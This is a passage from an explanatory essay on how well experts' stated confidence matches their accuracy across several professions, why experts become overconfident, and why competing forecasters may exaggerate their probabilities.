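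The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of their forecasts, and their average Brier score was 0.074. Their forecasts accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best foxes in Tetlock's study. They were also too cautious, and the correction that best fitted their record raised a stated 75% to about 90% and a stated 90% to almost 100%. A minister who cut one of their 90% forecasts to Friedman's 57% would have treated a nearly certain event as only slightly more likely than not.

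The analysts' good record doesn't seem to come from easy questions, such as predicting every month that two countries will not go to war. The forecast events happened either about 40% or about 60% of the time (the published figures fit both), so nobody could have scored well by giving the same answer throughout. Mandel and Barnes also had experts sort the forecasts into easier and harder ones, and the analysts were more underconfident on the harder ones, whereas in most studies people become more overconfident as questions get harder. The analysts did have an advantage over Friedman's officials, because they wrote their own forecasts and could stick to subjects they knew well.

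The 1,514 forecasts are also only some of the forecasts the analysts made. Mandel and Barnes left out about 16% of the unconditional forecasts because they used words like "could" or "might" and gave no number. They also left out about 20% of the rest, which were too vague to judge clearly whether they had come true. The Brier score rose to 0.090 when Mandel and Barnes put the vague forecasts back in with partial outcomes, and to 0.097 when they counted the forecasts without numbers as 50%, but both are still very good scores.

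The two studies can both be right, because the forecasts were made under different conditions. Friedman's officials answered alone and quickly. A Canadian forecast went through a manager and often through other experts and officials before it appeared, and the analyst had to defend it. Mandel and Barnes think that answering to sceptical readers made the analysts careful, whereas Tetlock's experts knew that he would only analyse their forecasts anonymously and in bulk. They also give a simpler reason in the Canadian magazine Policy Options, writing that it is hard to be overconfident "when you are correct most of the time".

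*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up by the same researchers, covered a larger sample of 3,622 forecasts, of which they could score 2,013. These used words such as "likely", which the researchers translated into numbers. The forecasts were again well calibrated and slightly underconfident, and the reports' most prominent judgements were as good as the rest.

Studies of American intelligence are less encouraging. Friedman cites Nicholas Miller's check of 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation from National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies' most authoritative reports. The judgements were quite overconfident at first and improved over time. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner examined 99 forecasts by American analysts and found them overconfident on some subjects, underconfident on others and poorly calibrated overall. Reports that go through review are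 therefore not always cautious, and a listener needs to know the particular office's track record.

### Doctors

Unlike the intelligence analysts, doctors often act on their own judgement within minutes. To test how well doctors' confidence matches their accuracy, researchers gave 118 general internists across the United States four written cases, two easier and two harder. The doctors saw each case in four stages: the patient's history, the physical examination, general test results, and the results of the test that settles the diagnosis. After each stage they listed up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

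The doctors diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and only 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence was 7.2 out of 10 on the easier cases and 6.4 on the harder ones. If a rating of 6.4 means roughly a 64% chance of being right, they were overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones.

The small difference in confidence matters more to a patient than the size of either gap. A patient can correct for a doctor who is always 17 points too sure. But these doctors were nearly as confident on cases they almost never got right as on cases they got right half the time, so no single discount would have worked for both. Their confidence discriminated poorly, in the terms used earlier. The surer doctors also asked for fewer of the additional tests that might have shown them they were wrong.

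The experiment shows that how sure a doctor sounds is a poor guide to whether a case is hard. It does not show that doctors misdiagnose 94% of difficult patients, because it included only two harder cases, which the researchers had picked for their difficulty, and the doctors could not talk to the patient or consult a colleague. A rating out of ten is also not a probability, and some of the doctors may have meant only that the diagnosis was their best guess. A patient can judge how hard a case is more directly by asking what else the illness could be and which test would tell the possibilities apart.

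### Finance chiefs

Unlike doctors, company finance chiefs always find out whether they were right. Every quarter, researchers at Duke University ask senior American finance executives what the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, will return over the next year. Along with their best guess, the executives give a low figure that they think the return has a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that they think it has a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. The actual return should land between the low and high figures 80% of the time.

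Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration*, analysed more than 13,300 stock market forecasts that executives gave in surveys over ten years. The actual return fell within the executives' 80% confidence ranges only 36% of the time. Executives who were too sure about the stock market were also too sure about their own firms' prospects, which they presumably knew far better.

The original researchers and two colleagues later repeated the test on newer surveys in *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020). The ranges did even worse after the middle of 2011, when they contained the true return 24.0% of the time, compared with 31.5% over the whole period from 2001 to 2017.

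The executives' average guess was a return of 5.0%, which matched the average return over the period, but their ranges were too narrow, averaging 14.3 percentage points. Anyone could have looked up that the middle 80% of twelve-month returns between 1950 and 2018 ran from a loss of 12.5% to a gain of 28.1%, a width of 40.6 points. Only 3.5% of the answers were that wide.

The narrowness of the executives' ranges alone could explain the poor results. Actual returns had a standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary, of 17.1 points, while the executives' ranges implied 5.5. If returns follow a bell curve and the range is centred on the right average, an 80% range based on a standard deviation of 5.5 extends about 7 points either side. With a true standard deviation of 17.1, returns would land inside that range about 32% of the time, almost exactly as often as they did.

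Executives learned only a little from their misses. After an outcome fell outside their range, they widened the next range by an average of 2.0 points, from a starting width of 12.3. At that rate, they would need fourteen misses to reach the historical width, but their adjustments shrank from 3.0 points after the first miss to none by the ninth. The executives who were most overconfident at the start adjusted least.

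These studies contain thousands of answers but far fewer independent tests. Everyone who answered in the same quarter was predicting the same number, and the one-year periods overlap, so the surveys cover only about sixteen separate years of the stock market. In the first quarter of 2008, none of the 280 executives gave a range that included the 47.2% fall that followed. Those 280 misses came from a single surprise, much as one polling error spoiled many of Wang's state forecasts. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the executives did even worse after 2011. But the exact hit rate depends heavily on what the market happened to do.

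### Economists and epidemiologists

Forecasting the economy is closer to an economist's daily work than forecasting the stock market is to a finance chief's. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has asked economists at banks and other firms for their forecasts every quarter since 1968. To measure uncertainty, the survey splits the possible values of, say, next year's inflation into ranges such as 0 to 1% and 1 to 2%, and each economist divides 100% probability among them, according to the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics.

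Campbell and Moore analysed 16,559 of these forecasts in *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2024). On average, the economists were 53% sure of the range they thought most likely but were right 23% of the time, according to The Irish Times' *professional forecasters cant forecast* (2024). When an economist put 100% on one range, the outcome fell outside it a third of the time. The economists showed little sign of optimism, according to Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024). Like the finance chiefs, they were about as likely to guess too low as too high, so averaging their forecasts cancels out some of the error. More experienced economists were right more often but also more confident, so the gap between their confidence and accuracy did not close.

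Other research on the same survey is more favourable to the economists over short periods. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) summarises a study by Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed, who examined forecasts made between 1982 and 2022. The economists judged their uncertainty fairly well for the months just ahead, but were overconfident about the economy a year or two out. His test and Campbell and Moore's treat near misses differently, which may partly explain why their results differ. If an economist forecasts growth of 1 to 2% and it turns out to be 2.1%, Campbell and Moore count a miss, whereas Del Negro's test compares the size of the error with the stated uncertainty, so it counts only a small one. On either test, a listener should trust an economist's certainty about this quarter more than the same economist's certainty about the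 year after next.

Epidemiologists made a similar mistake in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* describes a survey that asked experts for ranges they thought had a 75% chance of containing the year-end numbers of infections and deaths. Fewer than half of the true figures fell inside those ranges, and the pandemic was much worse than most of the experts had predicted. In the 2014 Ebola outbreak, experts' ranges were also too narrow, but they predicted a worse outbreak than the one that happened.

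Laypeople who answered the same COVID-19 questions were less accurate than the experts and more overconfident, including those who scored in the top quarter on a test of numerical skill. A listener who rejected the experts' estimates as too sure and relied on a confident neighbour's instead would have been worse off.

### Weather forecasters

Meteorologists are the standard example of experts who are as accurate as they say they are. Mandel and Barnes call them "very well calibrated", based on research that includes a 1984 review by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler. Someone with a rain gauge and a list of the forecasts can check their calibration within a season.

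Weather forecasters' work is unusually favourable to good calibration, which researchers usually credit to daily practice, help from computer models and quick feedback. Mandel and Barnes name expert bridge players as another well-calibrated group. Bridge players also make the same sort of prediction repeatedly, whether they will win the number of tricks they have bid, and find out within minutes.

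A good record on daily forecasts may not carry over to other questions in the same field. *Weather forecasts become more important for reducing mortality as the climate warms* reports a survey in early 2025 that asked American meteorologists how accurate weather forecasts would become, and how artificial intelligence, climate change, funding and staffing would affect them. The researchers justified relying on the meteorologists partly by the meteorologists' reputation for calibration. But meteorologists earned that reputation on forecasts they could check within days, and a question about the future of their profession is much more like the ones Tetlock asked. Their answers may still be the best available, but we can learn little from their record on daily forecasts about how sure they should be.

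### The professions side by side

The table compares what people in each profession said with what happened. The figure for the Canadian analysts is an estimate based on the correction that best fit their record.

| Who | How sure they were | How often they were right |
|---|---|---|
| Tetlock's political experts | 90% | About 70% |
| National security officials | 90% | 57% |
| National security officials | "Almost certain" | 68% |
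| Doctors, easier cases | 7.2 out of 10 | 55.3% |
| Doctors, harder cases | 6.4 out of 10 | 5.8% |
| Finance chiefs | 80% | 31.5% |
| Economists | 53% | 23% |
| Economists | 100% | About 67% |
| COVID-19 experts | 75% | Less than half |
| Canadian intelligence analysts | 75% | About 90% |
| Weather forecasters | Any level | About as often as they said |

The table does not rank the professions, because their tasks differed. The security officials judged whether statements were true, and guessing would be right about half the time. An economist has to pick one range out of several, and a doctor has to name one disease out of hundreds, so guessing would rarely succeed. The economists' 23% may therefore reflect more knowledge than the officials' 57%.

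The finance chiefs' figure comes from a third kind of task, in which people set their own range. Someone who sets the range too narrow can miss most of the time while having a very good idea of the average, as the finance chiefs did. If the researchers had asked them only whether the market would rise or fall, the executives might have looked much better.

Hit rates also depend on who chose the questions. Friedman and the researchers who tested the doctors chose questions partly because they were hard, while the Canadian analysts decided for themselves what to forecast. As Caplan said of Tetlock's book, different questions would have produced a different hit rate. Nobody has given all these professions the same questions.

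Comparisons within a single study are safer because everyone answered the same questions. The security officials were about as overconfident as online workers who took the same survey, despite having spent their careers on the subject. The COVID-19 experts were more accurate and better calibrated than the public.

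## Why experts come to believe too firmly

Friedman's officials answered a classroom survey, and the finance chiefs filled in a questionnaire for university researchers. Neither group had much to gain by exaggerating, so most of their excess certainty was probably sincere. Psychologists have proposed several causes, and one of the best known is that many experts never find out how often they are wrong.

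### Practice without feedback

Daniel Kahneman studied how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied people with good intuition, such as fire commanders. The two psychologists expected to disagree about experts but found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that experts develop reliable intuition only if their subject is regular enough to offer dependable clues and they have had long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

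Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could spot babies with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and found that they were using real signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Stock traders fail the first condition, because if they could predict a share's price from public information, the price would already reflect it.

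Experts who don't meet the conditions for reliable judgment can feel just as sure as those who do. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and was convinced he could tell how well each would do. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as sure about each candidate. He and Klein explain that confidence often depends more on how well the information fits together than on how good it is. Several weak clues that point the same way can feel like strong evidence, even if they all repeat one fact.

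More information can make people surer without making them more accurate. In a 1965 experiment described in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, Stuart Oskamp gave people a case study to read in parts. Their confidence grew as they read more, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. After the fourth part, more than 90% of them were overconfident.

Many experts get good feedback on only some of their work. A financial analyst may learn quickly whether she was right about a company's next quarter, but feedback on her long-term judgements is late, sparse and ambiguous. She may carry the confidence she gained from her quarterly judgements into her long-term ones. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule in most professions. Even weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature and rain than hail.

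People also tend to fill gaps in their feedback with what they expected. In a report to the Swedish research foundation Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, the psychologist Peter Juslin describes experiments in which people who got no feedback stored in memory the outcome they thought likely. Suppose a manager interviews 100 applicants and hires 50, of whom 30 do well, and that 30 of the 50 she rejected would also have done well. She was right about 30 of the people she hired and 20 of those she rejected, or 50 out of 100, which is no better than chance. But if she assumes that everyone she rejected would have failed, she will remember being right about 80.

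Kahneman and Klein's article is a review, so it does not test the two conditions experimentally. Some of their examples are also too sweeping. They cite an earlier list of professions whose experts perform poorly, which includes intelligence analysts, but the Canadian analysts did very well. They also call long-term political forecasting impossible, but Tetlock's nuclear proliferation specialists beat other forecasters over 25 years. A listener should therefore apply the two conditions to the particular question, not to the whole profession.

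Clear feedback does not always correct overprecision either. The finance chiefs learned every year what the stock market had done and still barely widened their ranges. Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors* describes a study in which Mannes and Moore asked people to estimate local temperatures. The participants allowed too little for their own errors, and feedback corrected this only when the researchers exaggerated the errors by a factor of 2.5.

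### Looking for reasons to be right

Feedback may fail because it teaches people to give lower numbers without changing how they weigh evidence. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff trained volunteers in eleven sessions of 200 questions each, telling them after each session how well calibrated they were. Almost all the improvement came after the first session, and it did not carry over to questions with different content. In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff ran two experiments to test their suspicion that people mostly notice evidence for the answer they have chosen.

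In the first, 73 volunteers answered general knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines lived in ancient India or ancient Rome. They gave the probability that they were right, from 50% to 100%. For each of ten more questions, they wrote down every reason they could think of for and against both options before choosing an answer. Their calibration improved markedly, and the remaining overconfidence was mostly in answers they rated at 90% or more.

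The volunteers drew their confidence from the reasons they wrote down for their chosen answer. Those who gave a strong first reason for it were much surer of it (r = .66), but the strength of their first reason against it was unrelated to their confidence (r = −.02).

The second experiment asked 200 volunteers to choose an answer and then write down a reason. One group had to give a reason supporting their answer, which made no difference to their calibration, presumably because they were already thinking of such reasons. Another group had to give a reason against their answer, and their calibration improved. This task was hard enough that the researchers had to drop 11 of the 66 people in the group, who wrote only or mostly supporting reasons. A third group gave one reason of each kind, and their calibration did not improve significantly. Their reasons against often only qualified their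 reasons for. A listener who wants to test an expert's certainty should therefore ask for the best reason the expert might be wrong, without also asking for a reason the expert might be right.

The volunteers answered trivia questions, and the gain in the second experiment was modest. Later experimenters have also reduced overprecision by making people consider how they might be wrong, so the general idea has held up fairly well. But researchers have not settled how much overprecision it explains, and Sieck (2007) noted that explanations still differed considerably.

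Klein developed a version of the exercise for organisations, called a premortem. Team members imagine that their plan has ended in disaster and spend two minutes writing down why. Kahneman and Klein recommend it because people think of more criticisms when told that a failure is certain, and because organisations tend to suppress doubts once they commit to a plan.

### Mistaking a few cases for the whole

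An expert who weighs all the evidence she remembers may still be too sure, because she remembers only some of the cases. *The naïve intuitive statistician* (Juslin, Winman and Hansson, 2007) proposes that people accurately describe the cases they remember but assume that the rest of the world looks the same, which it calls naive sampling.

Suppose an economist wants to estimate next year's inflation and recalls five similar cases. She gives the lowest and highest of the five as her range and feels almost sure that the answer lies inside it. If the new case comes from the same mix as the ones she remembers, it will fall inside her range only two-thirds of the time on average. She remembers the cases correctly, but a handful of cases usually misses the rare extremes. For n cases the average is (n − 1)/(n + 1), so she would need to remember nineteen for her range to catch 90% of new cases.

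Small samples can also make people too sure of yes-or-no claims. If a treatment works for 80% of patients, a doctor who has tried it on five patients has a 33% chance of seeing it work every time (0.8⁵). A doctor who saw no failures and took that experience as representative would be certain that the treatment always works, even though it fails one patient in five.

Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, note that people's probability judgements are often fairly realistic, but that asking for ranges produces extreme overconfidence. Naive sampling explains the difference. When people judge from a few remembered cases, the share of those cases above some level is imprecise but right on average, while their spread is usually too narrow. Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) found further support for the theory in four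 experiments. Their participants sometimes guessed values that they themselves knew to be the least likely, as one would expect if people estimate from a few cases that happen to come to mind. The theory has passed repeated tests, but many of them came from the group that proposed it.

The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern argue that range questions exaggerate how overconfident people are. Someone who asks when you will arrive for dinner wants to hear "around 5:30", and "between 5 and 8" would be useless. People may therefore give a narrow range because it is informative, even when a researcher asks for a range they are 90% sure of. In one study, people who had given ten 90% ranges estimated, on average, that six were right. In another, 80% ranges contained the truth 39% of the time when people gave the whole range at once, and 57% when they set the lower and upper limits separately.

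Dorst and Mandelkern are probably right that some of the measured overprecision does not reflect sincere belief. But in the second study, ranges set one limit at a time still missed more than twice as often as they should have. The finance chiefs also set their limits separately, so a wish to be informative explains less of their poor record. That wish doesn't explain why Friedman's officials were wrong so often about single statements, since saying 90% is no more informative than saying 60%.

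Some apparent overconfidence is a statistical effect of the test. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, criticised the common finding that people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. On a quiz with two options, confidence runs from 50% to 100%. If people are right only half the time, any error in their stated confidence must be upwards, so it will look like overconfidence. On questions that everyone gets right, any error will look like underconfidence.

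Researchers who want to know whether experts are irrational have to allow for such effects. Dorst (2023) argues in *Being Rational and Being Wrong* that calibration scores are a good guide to how wrong people's past judgements were but a poor guide to how rational they were. A listener doesn't need to know whether an expert reasoned well, because 90% claims that come true 70% of the time need the same correction either way.

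### Feeling like an expert

People who think of themselves as experts are more likely to believe they know things that nobody could know. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, asked people how familiar they were with financial terms, some of them invented. Those who rated their own financial knowledge highly claimed to recognise more of the invented terms, even after the researchers controlled for participants' actual knowledge. The effect was specific to the subject, so people who thought they knew a lot about biology were especially likely to claim to recognise invented biology terms.

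To test whether participants were just trying to look clever, the researchers warned some of them that the list contained fakes. People who felt knowledgeable still overclaimed more, which suggests that they believed what they said. The researchers also gave some participants an easy geography quiz and others a hard one. Those who took the easy quiz felt more expert and were more likely to say they had heard of places that do not exist. Because the researchers controlled which quiz each person took, this result is better evidence that feeling expert causes overclaiming than the results of the other studies.

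Atir and her colleagues linked overclaiming to how expert people felt, which is different from having a doctorate or twenty years' experience. Their research therefore gives only limited support to the British Psychological Society's conclusion, in its research digest, that experts are particularly prone to overclaiming. Claiming to recognise a made-up term is also a much smaller mistake than being 95% sure of a false forecast. The link appeared in several studies, all run by one team. It probably matters most when experts comment on a neighbouring field, where they may still feel like experts but know much less.

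### Forgetting the ways to be wrong

Moore (2022), in *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems*, argues that people in general are too certain because they fail to consider all the ways they could be wrong. There may be too many for anyone to consider, and an error that someone has not thought of cannot lower their confidence.

All the causes above fit this account. Missing feedback hides past errors, people rarely look for reasons against their own answer, small samples leave out unusual cases, and feeling like an expert makes people less likely to notice what they don't know. But because the account fits so many causes, it is hard to test against rival explanations.

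If Moore is right, how overconfident people are should depend on how easily they can see the ways to be wrong in a particular task. To test whether some people are more overconfident than others, the psychologist Sophia Li's team had the same participants predict baseball games, solve visual puzzles and guess people's weights. Li (2024) suggests that overconfidence depends more on the situation and how the question is asked than on the person. An expert who was badly overconfident on one subject may therefore be well calibrated on another.

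### Certainty that depends on an argument

Experts who base their certainty on a calculation often overlook the chance that the calculation is wrong. Suppose a report puts the risk of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the risk if the report's argument is sound. The full risk also includes the chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens anyway:

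P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means "the argument is sound". The report gives only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The reader has to estimate the other terms.

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe if it is. The first half of the formula is 0.000000001 × 0.999, or about one in a billion. The second is 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. The total is just over one in 100,000, about ten thousand times the stated risk. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the answer.

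A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, though most were rounding or copying slips.

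An argument can fail at three levels. The calculation may be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The model may leave something out, as when the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons but got 15 because they had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium. Or the underlying theory may be wrong or incomplete. Before anyone knew that radioactivity was heating the Earth, Lord Kelvin calculated that it was 20 to 40 million years old.

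In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2010) applies the same reasoning to claims that something is almost certain to happen. He imagines an election model that gives a candidate a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. The chance of a programming error is far higher than one in a billion, so a reader who knows nothing else should be much less confident than that. Alexander argues that this holds even if an error could just as easily have made the probability too low, because a reader without the model would start at about 50%, and the less they can trust the model, the closer they should stay to that figure.

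The same adjustment would have helped Sam Wang's readers in 2016, when his site gave Clinton a 99% chance of winning. A reader who thought there was a 10% chance that the model was badly wrong, and that the race was even in that case, would have put Clinton's chances at 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or about 94%. That is close to the 95% that Wang himself thought more reasonable.

Alexander's most extreme example is a creationist who put the odds against a living cell forming by chance at 10 to the power of 4,478,296 to one. The arithmetic may well be correct, but it assumes that the parts of a cell came together all at once and at random, which is not how biologists think life developed. The creationist did not account for the chance that the calculation was irrelevant.

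### The particle colliders

Ord and colleagues tested their formula on particle colliders, which some critics feared could destroy the Earth. One fear was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars, and from this they calculated a risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

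The experts' argument did turn out to have a flaw they had missed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If such collisions destroyed most planets, anyone able to ask about the risk would still be living on a planet that survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the collider still looked safe.

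The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was that it would create tiny black holes. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments for its safety, each meant to hold if the one before it failed. Several theories predict that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably keep their electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have produced black holes that got stuck in the Earth. If they were stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

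Giddings and Mangano published no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano gave odds below 1 in 10⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. That figure describes the risk only if the argument is sound. If there were a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, and a one in a million chance of disaster given a flaw, the risk would be one in 10 billion, which is tiny but 10³⁰ times Mangano's number.

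Ord and colleagues went further and argued that the safety report should not be the final word. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. With 6.5 billion people alive and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument.

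This is the weakest step in their case. Most errors in a safety argument would not make the collider dangerous, as the flaw in the earlier argument showed. One reader of Alexander's essay added that the theory suggesting tiny black holes might form also predicts that they evaporate. If that theory is wrong, there is less reason to expect black holes. The chance of disaster if the argument fails should be whatever one would have believed without the argument, and for an untested physical catastrophe that may be far below 0.15%. The formula is correct, but its result depends heavily on this chance, which nobody can measure.

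### Whether any strong claim survives

Any argument might be flawed, but people can still be nearly certain of some things because the chance of a flaw can become very small. In the table, only the chance of a flaw changes. The stated risk stays at one in a billion, and the risk if the argument is flawed stays at 1 in 100.

| Chance the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 10,000 |
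| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 90 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | About 1 in 990 million |

In the last row, the listener can accept the expert's number almost as stated. Repeated checking can justify this. If a method has made 10,000 predictions without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, and astronomers have tested the theory behind eclipse predictions in many other ways. Independent arguments also help. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

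A check is evidence for a claim only if it could have caught an error. For more than 30 years, biologists miscounted human chromosomes as 48, when there are 46. The number of experts who repeat a claim can therefore be larger than the number who have tested it.

Some very small probabilities need no special checking. The chance that a particular person wins a fair lottery with a billion players is one in a billion. As Alexander notes, the lottery might be rigged, but a listener has no more reason to think it is rigged in that person's favor than in anyone else's. Ord and colleagues reply similarly to the worry that their formula would forbid even dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of any way in which dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more likely to do that than not dropping it.

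The formula also has little effect on more moderate claims. Say an expert is 90% sure, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that her argument is worthless, in which case the probability would be 50%. Her 90% then falls only to 89.96%. Half of such arguments would have to be worthless to lower it to the 70% that Tetlock observed.

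## Why competing experts say more than they believe

An expert with calibrated beliefs can still have good reasons to sound surer than she is. She may want to win a contest, sell her advice, impress her colleagues or persuade an audience to act, and stating her honest probability may not be the best way to do any of these. Feedback and careful reasoning would not remove this overstatement, because her beliefs are already calibrated.

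### A race between two forecasters

The Brier score rewards honesty only when forecasters care about nothing but their own score. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, point out that most forecasting outside the laboratory is a competition with prizes for those at the top. Netflix, for example, offered $1 million to the team that best predicted its users' film ratings, and the Good Judgment Project's volunteers could compete for the superforecaster title. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who want to beat a rival as well as get a good score. They showed that such a forecaster should typically state a probability closer to 0 or 1 than the one she believes.

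In a simplified example, two forecasters both believe that an event has a 70% chance of happening. Each loses points equal to her Brier score, and the one with the lower score wins a bonus of 0.1 points, which they split if they tie. If both say 70%, each expects to lose 0.21 points and to collect half the bonus, 0.05.

Suppose one of them says 71% instead. Her expected loss rises by (0.71 − 0.70)², which is 0.0001. But she now beats her rival whenever the event happens, so her expected bonus rises from 0.05 to 0.07.

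The rival can reply with 72%, and so on. Suppose the rival has reached some higher number q. A forecaster who stays at 70% wins only if the event does not happen, so she expects a bonus of 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.03. If she goes just above q, she wins whenever the event does happen and expects 0.07, but she also loses an extra (q − 0.7)² points. Overtaking the rival is better than staying honest as long as

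0.4 × bonus > (q − 0.7)²

With a bonus of 0.1, the left side is 0.04, so the bidding can climb to 90%.

The forecasts do not settle at 90%, because a forecaster whose rival says 90% does better by going back to 70% and hoping that the event does not happen. The rival can then drop to 71%, and the race starts again. The only stable outcome is for both to choose unpredictably between 70% and 90%, favouring the higher numbers, with an average answer of about 83%. Each then expects to gain 0.03 after the loss from exaggerating, compared with 0.05 if both were honest. They would both benefit from a pact to say 70%, but each would be tempted to break it.

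A larger bonus leads to more exaggeration. In the table, both forecasters still believe 70%.

| Bonus for the better score | Highest probability worth stating | Average stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| 0.01 | 76% | 74% |
| 0.05 | 84% | 79% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 83% |
| 0.225 | 100% | 90% |

The bonus in the last row is only slightly larger than the 0.21 points an honest forecaster expects to lose, but it is enough to make someone who is 70% sure consider claiming complete certainty.

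Anyone checking these forecasters' records would conclude that they were overprecise, although both knew the true chance. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* makes the general point that exaggeration can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident, along with anyone who takes their numbers at face value. A listener who understands the incentive can correct for it. In the example with a bonus of 0.1, any answer between 70% and 90% means 70%. In practice, though, listeners rarely know how much an expert cares about beating her rivals.

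Forecasters who disagree also have a reason to exaggerate. Witkowski and colleagues describe two forecasters competing for a prize for the better score, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and another who believes it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 91% instead, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

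Some competitors do this deliberately. Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions, runs one every year on the American college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, said that he modelled the games and also built "a model of what the competitors are likely to submit". He then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five, which need not be the most accurate one.

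Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always make honesty the best strategy if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. Their solution is a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of the prize. With two forecasters, each starts with a 50% chance, which rises or falls by half the difference between their scores. When the 80% forecaster competes against the 90% forecaster, she has, by her own estimate, a 50.5% chance of winning if she says 80% and a 49.9% chance if she says 91%. On a single event, however, the lottery awards the prize almost at random. A version that runs a separate lottery for each of many unrelated events picks the best forecaster almost every time.

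Exaggeration can help someone who averages many forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which the simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than that of honest ones, because averaging honest forecasts tends to leave the result too close to the starting point. Methods that correct for this, like the Good Judgment Project's, usually beat simple averages and can make good use of honest forecasts.

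### Standing out and fitting in

Experts also worry about looking foolish, which can make them too cautious. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, compared this pressure with the pressure of competition, using economists who each predict a number, such as next year's growth.

Suppose everyone knows that the consensus forecast is 2%, and one economist has private information pointing to 4%. Both figures are typically off by one percentage point, so she should weight them equally, and her honest forecast is 3%.

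In a contest where the closest forecast wins the whole prize, she should say about 3.2%. Most of her rivals will be near the consensus, so if growth turns out close to 2%, she will share the prize with many of them. Moving slightly above 3% hardly changes her chance of being right, but if she is right, she will share the prize with fewer people. At 3.2% she is putting 62% of the weight on her private information instead of 50%. In effect, she is overstating how reliable it is, much as someone who believes 70% but says 90% overstates her confidence.

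Now suppose there is no prize, but clients will judge how good her information was. If they assume she is honest, they will work out from a forecast of 3% that her private information pointed to 4%. She expects growth of 3%, so she expects her information to look wrong by a full percentage point. She would prefer clients to think it had pointed to 3%, so she forecasts 2.5%, as an honest economist with that information would.

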